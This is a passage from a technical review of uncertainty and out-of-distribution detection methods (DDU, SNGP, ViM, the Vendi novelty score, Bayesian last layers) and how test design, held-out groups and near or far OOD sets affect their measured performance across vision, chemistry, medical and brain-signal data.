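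DDU can still detect OOD inputs well. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, its AUROC was 0.896 with house numbers as the OOD inputs, compared with 0.829 for an ensemble. Its density measures how unusual the features are, but features contain much information that is irrelevant to whether a prediction is right. At dusk, for example, a whole road may have unusual features even where the network labels it correctly. Postels and colleagues think SNGP does better because its uncertainty comes from the predictive distribution. DDU's softmax entropy might have detected some of the errors that its density missed.

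They also varied how strongly each method constrains its features and tested the networks on rotated digits. If preserving distance makes the uncertainty informative, a stronger constraint should help. The rank correlation between constraint strength and uncertainty quality was 0.61 for SNGP, but −0.43 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ. They suspect that the distances these constraints preserve mean little for images.

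### ViM

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines a network's features with its logits without retraining the network. The last layer discards some directions of the feature space, so an input's features can be very unusual in those directions without affecting its logits. However, a score based only on the features doesn't measure how closely the input resembles each class.

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) first finds the directions in which the training features vary most, typically 512 or 1,000 of them. The part of a new feature vector that lies outside these directions is its residual $r(x)$, and a long residual suggests an unfamiliar input. ViM then treats the length of the residual as the logit of an additional, "unfamiliar" class:

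$$l_0 = \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average highest logit}}{\text{average residual length}},$$

with both averages taken over training inputs. The score is the softmax probability of the additional class. It ranks inputs in the same order as

$$\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert - \log \sum_c e^{l_c},$$

whose second term, the energy score, is large when the network responds strongly to at least one class.

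Suppose the average highest logit is 10 and the average residual length is 5, so $\alpha = 2$. The table shows three inputs to a two-class classifier.

| Logits | Residual length | Highest class probability | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 3 | 4 | 0.9999 | 0.02 |
| 12 and 3 | 8 | 0.9999 | 0.98 |
| 3 and 2 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

The logits alone can't distinguish the first two inputs, and the residual alone can't distinguish the first from the third. ViM separates the first input from both others. A familiar input with an average highest logit and an average residual scores nearly 0.5, so ViM's score is not the probability that an input is OOD.

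Wang and colleagues tested ViM on networks that classify ImageNet photographs, using four sets of OOD images. These are the AUROCs for BiT, a convolutional network.

| OOD images | Energy | Residual | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.831 | 0.915 |
| Texture | 0.811 | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.989 |
| iNaturalist (species) | 0.845 | 0.768 | 0.857 | 0.893 |
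| ImageNet-O (chosen to fool detectors) | 0.636 | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.839 |

ViM beat both of its components on every collection, but two other scores did better than ViM on iNaturalist. One of them used only the class probabilities and reached 0.930. The iNaturalist images had the shortest residuals of the four collections, so the residual contributed less. ViM's advantage was also small on a vision transformer with broader pre-training, where its average AUROC was 0.962, compared with 0.960 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.949 for the energy score.

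### The Vendi Novelty Score

The score that Pasarkar and Dieng base on diversity combines the two signals by multiplying them. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and finds the main direction of each class. Let $a_c(x)$ be the squared cosine of the angle between input $x$ and that direction, and let $\bar a_c$ be its average over the class's training inputs. For a large class, the increase in diversity from adding $x$, multiplied by the size of the class, is approximately

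$$n_c(x) = 2\left(1 - \frac{a_c(x)}{\bar a_c}\right).$$

The novelty is zero if $x$ follows the main direction as closely as the average member of the class, and 2 if it is at right angles to it. The score then adds up the novelty for the $K$ most probable classes, with weights that depend on their probabilities $p_c$:

$$s(x) = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{top } K} p_c(x)^{\gamma}\, n_c(x).$$

An optional term subtracts the novelty relative to the whole training set, much as the relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance.

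The exponent $\gamma$ determines how the classifier's uncertainty affects the score. Suppose an input has a novelty of 1 for each of two classes. With $\gamma = 1$, the score is 1 whether the class probabilities are (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5). With $\gamma = 0.5$, the score is 1 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, so an uncertain prediction makes the input more suspect. In the ImageNet tests, the best exponent was 0.1 or 0.5, depending on the network, and setting it to 1 lowered the AUROC by about 0.01 to 0.02.

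Pasarkar and Dieng compared the score with 11 others on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, but did not include ViM. They chose the settings using images of random noise in place of OOD inputs. Its average AUROC was 0.931 on CIFAR-10 and 0.823 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.923 and 0.817 for the best competitors. On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, its AUROC was 0.885 and its FPR@95 was 39.0%, compared with 0.868 and 45.1% for the relative Mahalanobis distance on normalised features.

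The results behind that average differ between networks. On ResNet-50, AdaSCALE, a method that rescales the network's activations, reached 0.921, while the Vendi score reached 0.893. On a vision transformer, the relative Mahalanobis distance reached 0.881, slightly above the Vendi score's 0.875. But the Vendi score is much faster to compute. On ResNet-50, it took 0.78 milliseconds per image, including the network's own computation, compared with 65 for the relative Mahalanobis distance and 0.59 for a score based only on logits.

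Further tests indicate how much the class probabilities contribute. When Pasarkar and Dieng replaced the weighted sum with the lowest novelty over all classes, the AUROC fell from 0.893 to 0.850 on ResNet-50, but only from 0.875 to 0.873 on the vision transformer. Adding similar weights to the relative Mahalanobis distance raised its AUROC from 0.853 to 0.881 on ResNet-50 but slightly lowered it on CIFAR-10.

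Combining signals can also reduce performance. On the vision transformer, a feature-based reconstruction score had an AUROC of 0.724 and a logit-based score had 0.853. Their product had an AUROC of 0.847, lower than that of the logit-based score alone.

### The same distance in either role

SNGP, like DUQ, is implicit under the unchanged-predictor rule. ViM and the Vendi score use the classifier's own uncertainty, but they are explicit under this rule, like DDU's density.

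Whether an uncertainty measure is implicit or explicit depends on whether it comes from the model that makes the predictions, not on whether it uses distance. For example, if a chemist predicts melting temperatures with a Gaussian process, its variance is an implicit measure. If the chemist instead predicts with a random forest and uses the Gaussian process only to flag unfamiliar molecules, the same variance is an explicit measure.

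## Testing the measures on data from elsewhere

How useful a measure looks depends heavily on the test data. A sound test holds out data that differ from the training data in a way likely to occur in use. The tester decides in advance whether the score should identify unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions, estimate the size of errors, or give reliable probabilities. The test is repeated over several distribution shifts and training runs.

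### Holding out whole groups

The usual test set is a random fifth of the data and rarely contains anything unfamiliar. Suppose a chemical data set consists of 100 families of 20 similar compounds. A test compound has no relative in the training set only if its 19 relatives all land in the test set too. The probability of that is about $0.2^{19}$, which is practically zero. Even in families of three, it is only 4%. A random split therefore mostly measures how well a model and its uncertainty score work on close relatives of the training compounds.

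Testers can imitate out-of-distribution inputs by holding out whole groups from the training data. A chemist can hold out entire families of compounds, as Hosni and colleagues did for their COX-2 model. A hospital can hold out every scan from one site, and a bank can train on older loans and test on newer ones. Testers can imitate a new class by removing one class from the training data and including it in the test.

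These splits imitate different shifts. Scans from another hospital usually show the same organs and diseases but look different, which is mainly covariate shift, while holding out a class creates a semantic shift. A score that works on one may fail on the other, so the split should match the shift the user expects.

A held-out group also gives a fair test only if it wasn't used to choose settings, such as the number of neighbours in a distance score. If a chemist picks the number that best separates one held-out family, the result shows how well the score works on a shift known in advance. Testing the score on a second held-out family is fairer.

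### The same score on different questions

A detector can recognise unfamiliar molecules perfectly and still be poor at recognising wrong predictions. Suppose a detector ranks every unfamiliar molecule as more suspect than every familiar one, but orders the molecules within each group at random. The test set has 100 molecules from each group, and the classifier is wrong on 10% of the familiar ones and 30% of the unfamiliar ones.

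The detector's AUROC is 1 for recognising unfamiliar molecules and 0.66 for recognising errors. The 40 wrong and 160 right predictions form 6,400 pairs. The detector correctly orders the 2,700 pairs in which the wrong prediction is for an unfamiliar molecule and the right one is for a familiar molecule. It also correctly orders, by chance, half of the 3,000 pairs in which both molecules are familiar or both are unfamiliar, for a total of 4,200 out of 6,400.

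If a random split leaves only 20 unfamiliar molecules among 1,000, the same calculation gives 0.52, barely better than guessing. The detector and the error rates are the same, but there are too few unfamiliar molecules for the detector to affect the result much.

Calibration and coverage should be reported separately for the held-out group, because overall figures can hide poor results there. Suppose a model's 90% intervals contain 91% of the values for 950 familiar molecules but only 60% for 50 unfamiliar ones. The overall coverage is still 89.5%, close to the intended 90%.

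Repeated training runs show how much of a difference between scores is due to chance. Raina and Schmah tested an ordinary digit classifier on handwritten characters from other alphabets. The AUROC of its softmax entropy was 0.145 with 500 training images, 0.858 with 1,000 and 0.717 with 5,000. Training-set size alone is unlikely to explain these differences, and a tester who trained only one network could have judged the measure good or bad depending on the number of images used.

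### Near and far test sets

Researchers usually take OOD images from collections other than the training set, and the choice of collection can make detection easy or hard. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) lists the collections in the OpenOOD benchmark. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which, like CIFAR-10, contain small photographs of objects. The far OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

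A detector can do well on such far OOD images for reasons unrelated to the classes. A score based only on how much of an image is black would separate most handwritten digits from photographs, but would be useless for recognising a new kind of animal. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), two methods designed to find small visual defects in manufactured products did very well on far OOD images. The paper describes near OOD detection, where the images look alike but the classes differ, as harder and closer to what users need.

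The ranking of methods can also change between near and far inputs. The table shows AUROCs from *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) for networks trained on CIFAR-100 and on the full ImageNet collection. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant before computing the highest class probability. OpenMax adjusts the class scores according to their distance from the average scores of each class. ReAct caps unusually large activations.

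| Method | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.809 | 0.787 | 0.771 | 0.876 |
| OpenMax | 0.764 | 0.795 | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| ReAct | – | 0.804 | 0.774 | 0.937 |

OpenMax did better than the highest class probability on far OOD images but worse on near ones, for both networks. On ImageNet, ReAct beat the highest class probability by 0.085 on far images but by only 0.014 on near ones. Averaging over all the OOD collections would hide these differences. The labels "near" and "far" also don't always match difficulty, since the highest class probability did slightly worse on the far images than on the near ones for CIFAR-100.

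These results are from 2023, and newer methods have scored higher. But the best method still depends on the network, as it did in Pasarkar and Dieng's 2026 tests on the same benchmark.

### Predicting errors on chemical data

Klingspohn and colleagues tested whether novelty or confidence better identifies wrong predictions. They trained six types of classifier, including random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, on ten chemical data sets. For each classifier they compared its own confidence measures with seven novelty measures, all based on a new compound's five nearest training compounds.

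For all six classifiers, every confidence measure had a better average rank over the ten data sets than every novelty measure. With random forests, the class probability ordered the predictions significantly better than chance on all ten data sets. The best novelty measure, based on the angle between descriptor vectors, did so on five data sets, and the average Euclidean distance did so on four. None of the three measures based on Tanimoto distance did so on any data set.

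To calculate the AUROCs in this study, Klingspohn and colleagues ordered all compounds from the most reliable prediction of one class to the most reliable prediction of the other, then measured how well this order separated the true classes. The AUROCs therefore depend partly on the classifier's accuracy and don't directly show how well a measure separates wrong predictions from right ones.

On the Ames data set, which records whether compounds cause mutations, the random forest correctly classified 82.3% of the compounds in one class and 77.0% of those in the other. If compounds are paired at random, one from each class, the forest classifies both correctly in 63% of pairs and misclassifies both in 4%. Whatever the reliability score, the first group of pairs is in the right order and the second is in the wrong order. The score affects the order of only the remaining 33%. Ordering those pairs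 at random gives an AUROC of 0.797, and ordering them perfectly gives 0.959.

The forest's class probability reached an AUROC of 0.87, and the best novelty measure reached 0.81. Of the pairs that the score could affect, the class probability therefore ordered about 73% correctly and the novelty measure about 54%, which is only slightly better than chance. The difference between the two kinds of measure is larger than it appears from the AUROCs.

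When a classifier is almost always right, no uncertainty measure can help much. On a data set for the clotting enzyme factor Xa, random ordering gives 0.954 and perfect ordering 0.998. On a liver toxicity data set, the best measure for a random forest reached only 0.59. The forest classified these compounds poorly, and its class probabilities were no more reliable than its predictions.

According to Klingspohn and colleagues, novelty measures are weak because a molecule far from the training data may also be far from the decision boundary and on the correct side of it. A distance score can't distinguish that molecule from an equally remote one on the wrong side. They add that distances between molecules become more alike with so many descriptors.

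The test design may also have contributed. Klingspohn and colleagues divided nine of the data sets at random and used published partitions for the tenth, so most test compounds were probably similar to some in the training set. Their results are good evidence that class probabilities predict errors better than distance does for such compounds, but they don't show whether this holds for entire families of new compounds.

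The standard deviation across a forest's trees also ranked slightly below the average class probability, probably because it misses cases that all the trees agree are ambiguous.

### Later comparisons in chemistry, medicine and vision

With neural networks, researchers could measure distance in a network's feature space, and the results became more mixed. In 2019, Janet and colleagues reported that this distance predicted errors in chemical predictions better than widely used alternatives such as ensembles. In 2020, Hirschfeld and colleagues compared many uncertainty measures for predicting molecular properties and found that none was best on every data set. In 2023, Tan and colleagues found that single-network methods, which need less computation, did not consistently outperform ensembles in models of the forces between atoms.

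In 2020, Ulmer and colleagues tested uncertainty measures on medical records from groups of patients that a hospital might plausibly see but that were missing from the training data. Almost none of the measures convincingly detected these patients as out-of-distribution. In 2024, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh compared uncertainty methods for image classifiers on several tasks and found that the best method depended on the task.

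These studies suggest that whether distance or model uncertainty is the better measure depends on the task and the shift. With the Covid-19 lung scans, for example, distance was good at detecting scans from elsewhere but poor at detecting wrong outlines.

### Brain signals from an unfamiliar movement

A brain-computer interface classifies electrical signals from the scalp, for example to move a cursor when the user imagines moving a hand. If the user does something the classifier has not learned, the device should do nothing. Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* by holding out one class at a time.

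Each of their three data sets contains four classes, such as the left hand, right hand, feet and tongue. For each person and each held-out class, they trained a network on the other three classes and tested whether seven scores could recognise signals from the held-out class. Half of each test set came from that class. The table shows the median AUROC over people and held-out classes. DUQ and the nearest-neighbour score both measure distance in feature space, but DUQ counts as implicit because it also uses that distance to choose the class.

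| Score | Kind | BNCI2014 | Schirrmeister2017 | Stieger2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Implicit | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| Energy | Implicit | 0.530 | 0.543 | 0.673 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Implicit | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Ensemble | Implicit | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
| DUQ (distance) | Implicit | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.472 |
| DDU (density) | Explicit | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
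| Nearest neighbours (distance) | Explicit | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.632 |

Dropout was significantly better than every other score when Mulder and colleagues averaged over the data sets, although the ensemble had a slightly higher median on the largest one. DUQ and DDU did about as well as guessing throughout. DUQ may have done poorly partly because Mulder and colleagues trained it on top of a fixed network, whereas its inventors trained the whole network together.

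The two distance-based scores, DUQ and the nearest-neighbour score, did badly even though the way they were tuned would normally favour them. Mulder and colleagues chose the settings for both using one person's signals from the held-out class, then excluded that person from the test.

Brain signals are much noisier than photographs, so even familiar movements often produce uncertain predictions. A score that works well on photographs can therefore fail on brain signals, even if unfamiliar inputs raise it by just as much. For example, suppose a score is normally distributed for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and averages 1 unit higher for unfamiliar ones. If the standard deviation in each group is 0.5, the AUROC is 0.92. If noise raises the standard deviation to 2, the AUROC falls to 0.64.

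This also fits Mulder and colleagues' finding that classification performance and OOD detection performance were strongly linked. On the largest data set, the rank correlation between them was 0.83 for dropout and 0.77 for the highest class probability. When a network classifies a person's familiar movements well, it is less uncertain about them, so unfamiliar movements are easier to distinguish. The correlation for DDU was −0.05, so better classification didn't help its density score detect OOD inputs.

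The results also depended on which class Mulder and colleagues held out. In the largest data set, rest and movements of both hands were easier to detect than movements of the left or right hand alone, whose signals are roughly mirror images of each other. Individual results varied widely too. For DDU on the Schirrmeister data, the middle half of the AUROCs spanned 0.39, with a median of 0.504, so a test on one person with one held-out class could have made DDU look excellent or worse than chance.

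### Classifiers trained on few images

In their comparison of Bayesian and ordinary networks, Raina and Schmah also tested nearest-neighbour distances between logits. The table shows AUROCs for each type of training image, averaged over four OOD collections.

| Score | Digits, 1,000 training images | CIFAR-10, 5,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary network | 0.733 | 0.905 |
| Entropy, Bayesian network | 0.918 | 0.912 |
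| Mutual information, Bayesian network | 0.904 | 0.687 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, ordinary network | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, Bayesian network | 0.865 | 0.813 |

For an ordinary network, distance was better than entropy on the digits but worse on CIFAR-10. The digit networks learned from scratch, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. This difference may explain why the CIFAR-10 networks' class probabilities were more informative, and why the Bayesian network improved the entropy score by 0.185 on the digits but by only 0.007 on CIFAR-10.

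Part of the Bayesian network's advantage on the digits probably comes from its higher classification accuracy. With 1,000 training images, it classified 95.2% of test digits correctly, compared with 88.3% for the ordinary network. Comparing equally accurate networks would show how much of the advantage comes from better uncertainty estimates.

Some individual results also differ from the averages. With only 500 training digits, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.991 in the ordinary network and 0.883 in the Bayesian one for characters from other alphabets. On images of clothing, the Bayesian network did better, at 0.807 compared with 0.771.

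Mutual information was almost as good as entropy on the digits but much worse on CIFAR-10. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the prior. They used a mixture of two Gaussians for each weight on the digits but a single Gaussian on CIFAR-10, which may have allowed too little variation between the sampled networks. They also changed the images and the type of network, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prior.

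### Synthetic data with known probabilities

With real data, the true probability of each class is unknown, so a tester can't tell whether confidence far from the training data is justified. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) avoided this problem in *Calibrated and uncertain?* by generating their own data. Each input is a point on a plane, and the probability of each class depends only on the point's distance from the centre.

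They compared six classifiers. Four used neural networks: an ensemble, an ensemble trained to encourage disagreement, an evidential network and a dropout network. The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which describes the training data with a flexible number of overlapping clusters. Nearly all the training points lay within 20 or 30 units of the centre, depending on the data set. One OOD test set lay 80 to 120 units from the centre, and another lay 700 to 1,000 units away.

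All six classifiers were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test points. But the uncertainty of the neural networks, which used ReLUs, did not rise on either OOD test set, and it was almost zero for the two ensembles and the dropout network. The Gaussian process and the mixture model became more uncertain, although the mixture model behaved erratically in places. In another test where both classes had the same distribution, only the mixture model was highly uncertain about OOD points.

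Good calibration on familiar data therefore did not indicate how the uncertainty would behave on data from elsewhere. The networks' uncertainty was low partly because Grefsrud and colleagues measured it as the standard deviation of the predicted probability, which must be small when every network gives a class a probability close to 0.

But some of this confidence was justified. In one of the two data sets, the formula that generates the points gives class 1 a probability of about 5% at a distance of 20 and about one in ten billion at a distance of 100. In the outer part of the ordinary test data, the networks' probabilities almost exactly matched the true ones, while those from the Gaussian process and the mixture model were too close to 0.5.

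The ranking of the classifiers therefore depends on the task. The Gaussian process was better at recognising unfamiliar points because its uncertainty increased. The networks gave more accurate probabilities in the outer part of this data set, but only because the pattern they had learned happened to continue there, which could not have been predicted from the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from a few small synthetic data sets.

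### Uncertainty and distance over eight domains

Most studies compare how well measures separate two groups. Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, also tested how closely a model's uncertainty follows distance as data become less familiar. They used encoders, networks that turn a stretch of measurements over time into a list of numbers for later predictions. Each encoder had been trained on a single source, such as a generator's shaft torque or sound.

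Toure and colleagues measured uncertainty by drawing 50 sets of weights from an encoder's approximate posterior and running the same inputs through each. They took the standard deviation of each number in the output across the 50 runs, averaged these, and divided the result by the same figure for data from the encoder's training source. A ratio of 2 means twice as much uncertainty as on data from that source.

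To measure the distance between data sets, they summarised each one by eight statistics: its mean, standard deviation, three percentiles and three autocorrelations, which measure how strongly values at different times are related. They rescaled each statistic by its variation over the four training sources and took the root-mean-square difference. The distance therefore doesn't depend on the encoder's weights. The table shows the results for the encoders trained on torque and on sound.

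| Data set | Distance from torque | Uncertainty, torque encoder | Distance from sound | Uncertainty, sound encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque at 45% power | 0 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| Generator sound | 1.06 | 3.18 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Human motion | 1.06 | 0.96 | 1.87 | 0.78 |
| Weather | 1.13 | 3.91 | 1.06 | 1.29 |
| Transformer temperature | 1.74 | 7.76 | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Torque at 10% power | 4.04 | 18.6 | 3.70 | 2.98 |
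| Torque at 90% power | 30.8 | 144 | 30.5 | 3.04 |
| Electricity consumption | 420 | 1,878 | 420 | 2.76 |

Uncertainty mostly rose with distance from the training data. The rank correlation between the two across the eight domains was 0.93 for the torque encoder, 0.81 for the sound encoder and 0.91 for a third encoder trained on transformer temperatures. But uncertainty was sometimes higher for a closer domain than for a farther one. The torque encoder's uncertainty was also more than three times as high for generator sound as for human motion, although the two are equally far from the torque data.

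The sound encoder was less uncertain about human motion and torque at 45% power than about its own training source, with ratios of 0.78 and 0.75. Anyone using this uncertainty to detect unfamiliar data would have accepted both. The torque encoder's ratio for human motion was also slightly below 1. The sound encoder's uncertainty stopped growing at a ratio of about 3, so it couldn't distinguish torque at 10% power from electricity consumption, which is over a hundred times farther from the training source.

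Toure and colleagues use a small example to show that such low ratios can occur even when the calculation is correct. In a simplified version, an encoder has two inputs and the output $a(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, and its weights vary independently. Suppose $a$ and $b_1$ each have mean 1 and variance 1, and $b_2$ has mean 2 and variance 4. If all training inputs are $(0, 1)$ or $(0, -1)$, the output has a variance of 12. The unfamiliar inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ depend on $b_1$, which varies less than $b_2$. Their output variance is only 3, so the uncertainty ratio is $\sqrt{3/12} = 0.5$. Toure and colleagues did not establish whether this happened in the sound encoder.

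The strong correlations may partly reflect the units of measurement. The distance is calculated from unscaled values, so a data set with large numbers lies far from the others. Large inputs also tend to increase a network's outputs and the variation between them. For the three most distant data sets, the torque encoder's uncertainty was 4.6, 4.7 and 4.5 times the distance. This nearly constant ratio suggests that both measures mainly responded to the size of the numbers. Repeating the comparison after rescaling each data set would show whether uncertainty also depends on differences in pattern.

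The study also compared distance and uncertainty as ways to choose encoders for new data. For each of seven new data sets, Toure and colleagues selected three of 17 encoders, either those whose training source was nearest or those with the lowest uncertainty ratios. They combined the selected encoders, trained a forecasting network on the result, and repeated this with three random seeds.

Choosing by uncertainty lowered the average squared error only slightly, from 0.406 to 0.398, and raised it on some data sets. It had a clearer effect on the forecast intervals. Choosing by uncertainty gave intervals that were slightly narrower on average, yet those meant to contain 90% of values contained 89.0%, compared with 82.3% when choosing by distance. In this test, distance also gave the same score to all encoders trained on the same source, so it couldn't be used to choose between them.

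Uncertainty was more useful for excluding poor encoders than for ranking good ones. The four encoders with the lowest uncertainty ratios gave an average squared error of 0.390, compared with 0.509 for four chosen at random from all 17. But four chosen at random from the eight with the lowest ratios did slightly better, with 0.379.

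## Unfamiliar inputs that neither kind flags

Suppose a network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart receives a picture of a dog. That task doesn't require any feature that distinguishes dogs from cats, so feature collapse can give the dog the same features as an ordinary cat. If this happens, neither an explicit nor an implicit measure based on the network will flag the dog.

Li and colleagues argue that such cases reveal a flaw in the whole approach, not just in particular scores. Users of OOD detection want the probability that an input came from a different distribution, which can't be estimated from atypical features or from uncertainty between known classes. The argument is mainly about classifiers trained only on ID data. It doesn't directly cover distances between molecular fingerprints, which need no classifier, but these distances have a similar problem when the fingerprint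 omits whatever is new about a molecule.

### Features that hide the difference

Li and colleagues trained this network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of the test images correctly, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats.

Training on three classes does little to make a network learn many features, so they also studied four networks trained on ImageNet. They used three collections of OOD images: textures, photographs of species from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes that the networks were not trained to recognise. For each network and collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on both ID and OOD features. They treat the oracle's AUROC as the best that any feature-based score could achieve, since an ordinary detector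 has no OOD examples to learn from. They treat the shortfall from 1 as irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still over 5% for the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data.

This error isn't strictly "irreducible", because the linear oracle can only draw a flat boundary. Suppose the ID features lie near 0 on some axis, while half of the OOD features lie near −5 and half near 5. A linear score on that axis has an AUROC of 0.5, but the distance from 0 separates the groups almost perfectly. A more flexible oracle, or one that used features from earlier layers, might therefore have a smaller error. No oracle could separate ID and OOD inputs whose features coincide, however, and Pearce and colleagues also described this limit.

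The Mahalanobis distance did considerably worse than the oracle, largely because it also counts directions that don't help to separate ID from OOD inputs. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the ID and OOD features together and kept the number of components that gave the highest AUROC, which raised it by more than 10 percentage points on average. This method requires OOD data, and the best components for one OOD dataset may work poorly for another. On one vision transformer, the 32 components that helped with ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and iNaturalist species. The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to remove irrelevant directions using only ID data, but it gave little or no improvement on the vision transformers.

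### Ambiguous familiar images and confident mistakes

Label uncertainty can miss unfamiliar inputs and also flag familiar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be uncertain about them even though they are ID. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD. Logit-based scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Because these photographs were chosen for having several labels, the figure doesn't describe ordinary ImageNet images, but it does indicate what to expect where familiar inputs are often ambiguous.

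Uncertainty measures can miss an OOD input that clearly resembles one class more than the others. A small network trained on photographs of cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. The dog images were ordinary photographs, so this differs from the overconfidence of ReLU networks on inputs scaled far beyond the training data. In larger networks, the logit-based scores could barely distinguish striped textures from ImageNet photographs.

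These examples show that the failure happens, but not how often. A broader test ran 14 ImageNet models on the same three OOD collections. The highest class probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and three other logit-based scores also averaged more than 60%. A random score would have an FPR@95 of 95%, so these scores help distinguish OOD images from in-distribution ones, but they miss most OOD images at this threshold.

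An earlier paper defends label uncertainty for one type of OOD input. Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, start from how researchers build image collections. Several annotators label each image, and the researchers keep only the images on which they agree. Annotators who must label a radio as "cat" or "dog" can only guess, so they will probably disagree and the radio will be left out. If $S$ annotators label an image independently and each chooses class $c$ with probability $p_c$, the probability that they don't all agree is

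$$1 - \sum_c p_c^S.$$

If ten annotators independently choose between two classes, the probability that they do not all agree is 0.998 for class probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and 0.096 for (0.99, 0.01). High label uncertainty therefore indicates an input without a well-defined label, provided that the network's probabilities match the annotators'.

Training on the agreed images alone doesn't ensure this match. In Wang and Aitchison's test on two interlocking crescents of points, a network trained without outliers was certain almost everywhere except near the boundary between the classes. Their account explains what probabilities a network should return for a radio, but a network may return different ones, as in Li and colleagues' examples.

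### Why epistemic uncertainty shrinks

Epistemic uncertainty measures disagreement between models instead of ambiguity between labels, but Li and colleagues argue that it can still miss OOD inputs because it shrinks as ID data accumulate. With unlimited data, they argue, the posterior concentrates on a single setting of the parameters, which leaves no epistemic uncertainty about any input. Yet an airplane is still OOD for a model trained on pictures of cats and dogs, however many of those pictures the training set contains.

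They illustrate this with a Laplace approximation. They fitted a Bayesian last layer to features from a network trained on ImageNet, to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection worsened until it was close to that of an ordinary last layer with a single setting of its weights.

The formula for a Bayesian last layer shows why. In the earlier example, a logit with mean 3 and variance 9 gave an averaged probability of 0.80. The variance is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of similar training data. If the mean stays the same, ten times as much data lowers the variance to 0.9 and raises the probability to 0.93, and a hundred times as much raises it to 0.95, the same as without averaging.

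However, the variance only shrinks in directions that the training data cover. Suppose a linear model has two weights, each with a prior variance of 1, and the noise variance is also 1. If all $n$ training inputs are (1, 0), the prediction variance is $1/(1+n)$ at (1, 0) but stays at 1 at (0, 1) for any $n$. This example supports de Mathelin and colleagues' claim that uncertainty outside the training domain may stay large even with infinitely many observations. But if the second feature is instead 0.1 in half the training inputs and −0.1 in the other half, the variance at (0, 1) is $1/(1+0.01n)$, which falls to 0.5 after 100 observations and to 0.01 after 10,000. Li and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that ID data eventually determine all the model parameters that matter, and it does not hold in general.

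Smaller uncertainty also doesn't necessarily make detection worse. After those 10,000 observations, the variance at (1, 0) is only 0.0001, so the variance at the unfamiliar input is still about a hundred times larger. A score that isolates epistemic uncertainty, such as mutual information, could still rank the two inputs correctly. Ordinary ambiguity between labels can hide such a small difference in the highest averaged probability or the total entropy.

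Raina and Schmah's experiments on digits show what happens at realistic sizes. The table gives AUROCs averaged over their four OOD collections.

| Training images | Mutual information, Bayesian network | Entropy, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.867 | 0.468 |
| 1,000 | 0.904 | 0.733 |
| 5,000 | 0.953 | 0.794 |

Mutual information became better at detecting OOD inputs as the data grew, but its advantage over ordinary entropy narrowed from 0.40 to 0.16. This narrowing would follow from Li and colleagues' argument, but over this range the benefit of a better-trained network outweighed any loss of epistemic uncertainty. Five thousand images are too few to test what happens as the data grows indefinitely.

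### Why a better density model can detect worse

A generative model needs no class labels, so it can't confuse label uncertainty with unfamiliarity. But its density is only part of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ is OOD are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}.$$

An ideal score for detecting OOD inputs is the ratio of an input's density under the OOD distribution to its density under the ID distribution. A density model fitted to ID data estimates only the denominator. If OOD inputs were equally likely to appear anywhere, the numerator would be constant and ID density alone would be an ideal score. Otherwise, an input can have low density under the ID distribution and even lower density under the OOD distribution.

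Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The true ID density is the same at −2 and 2, but $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x \mid \text{ID})$ is 0.0025 at −2 and 7.4 at 2, so a detector should treat the two points very differently.

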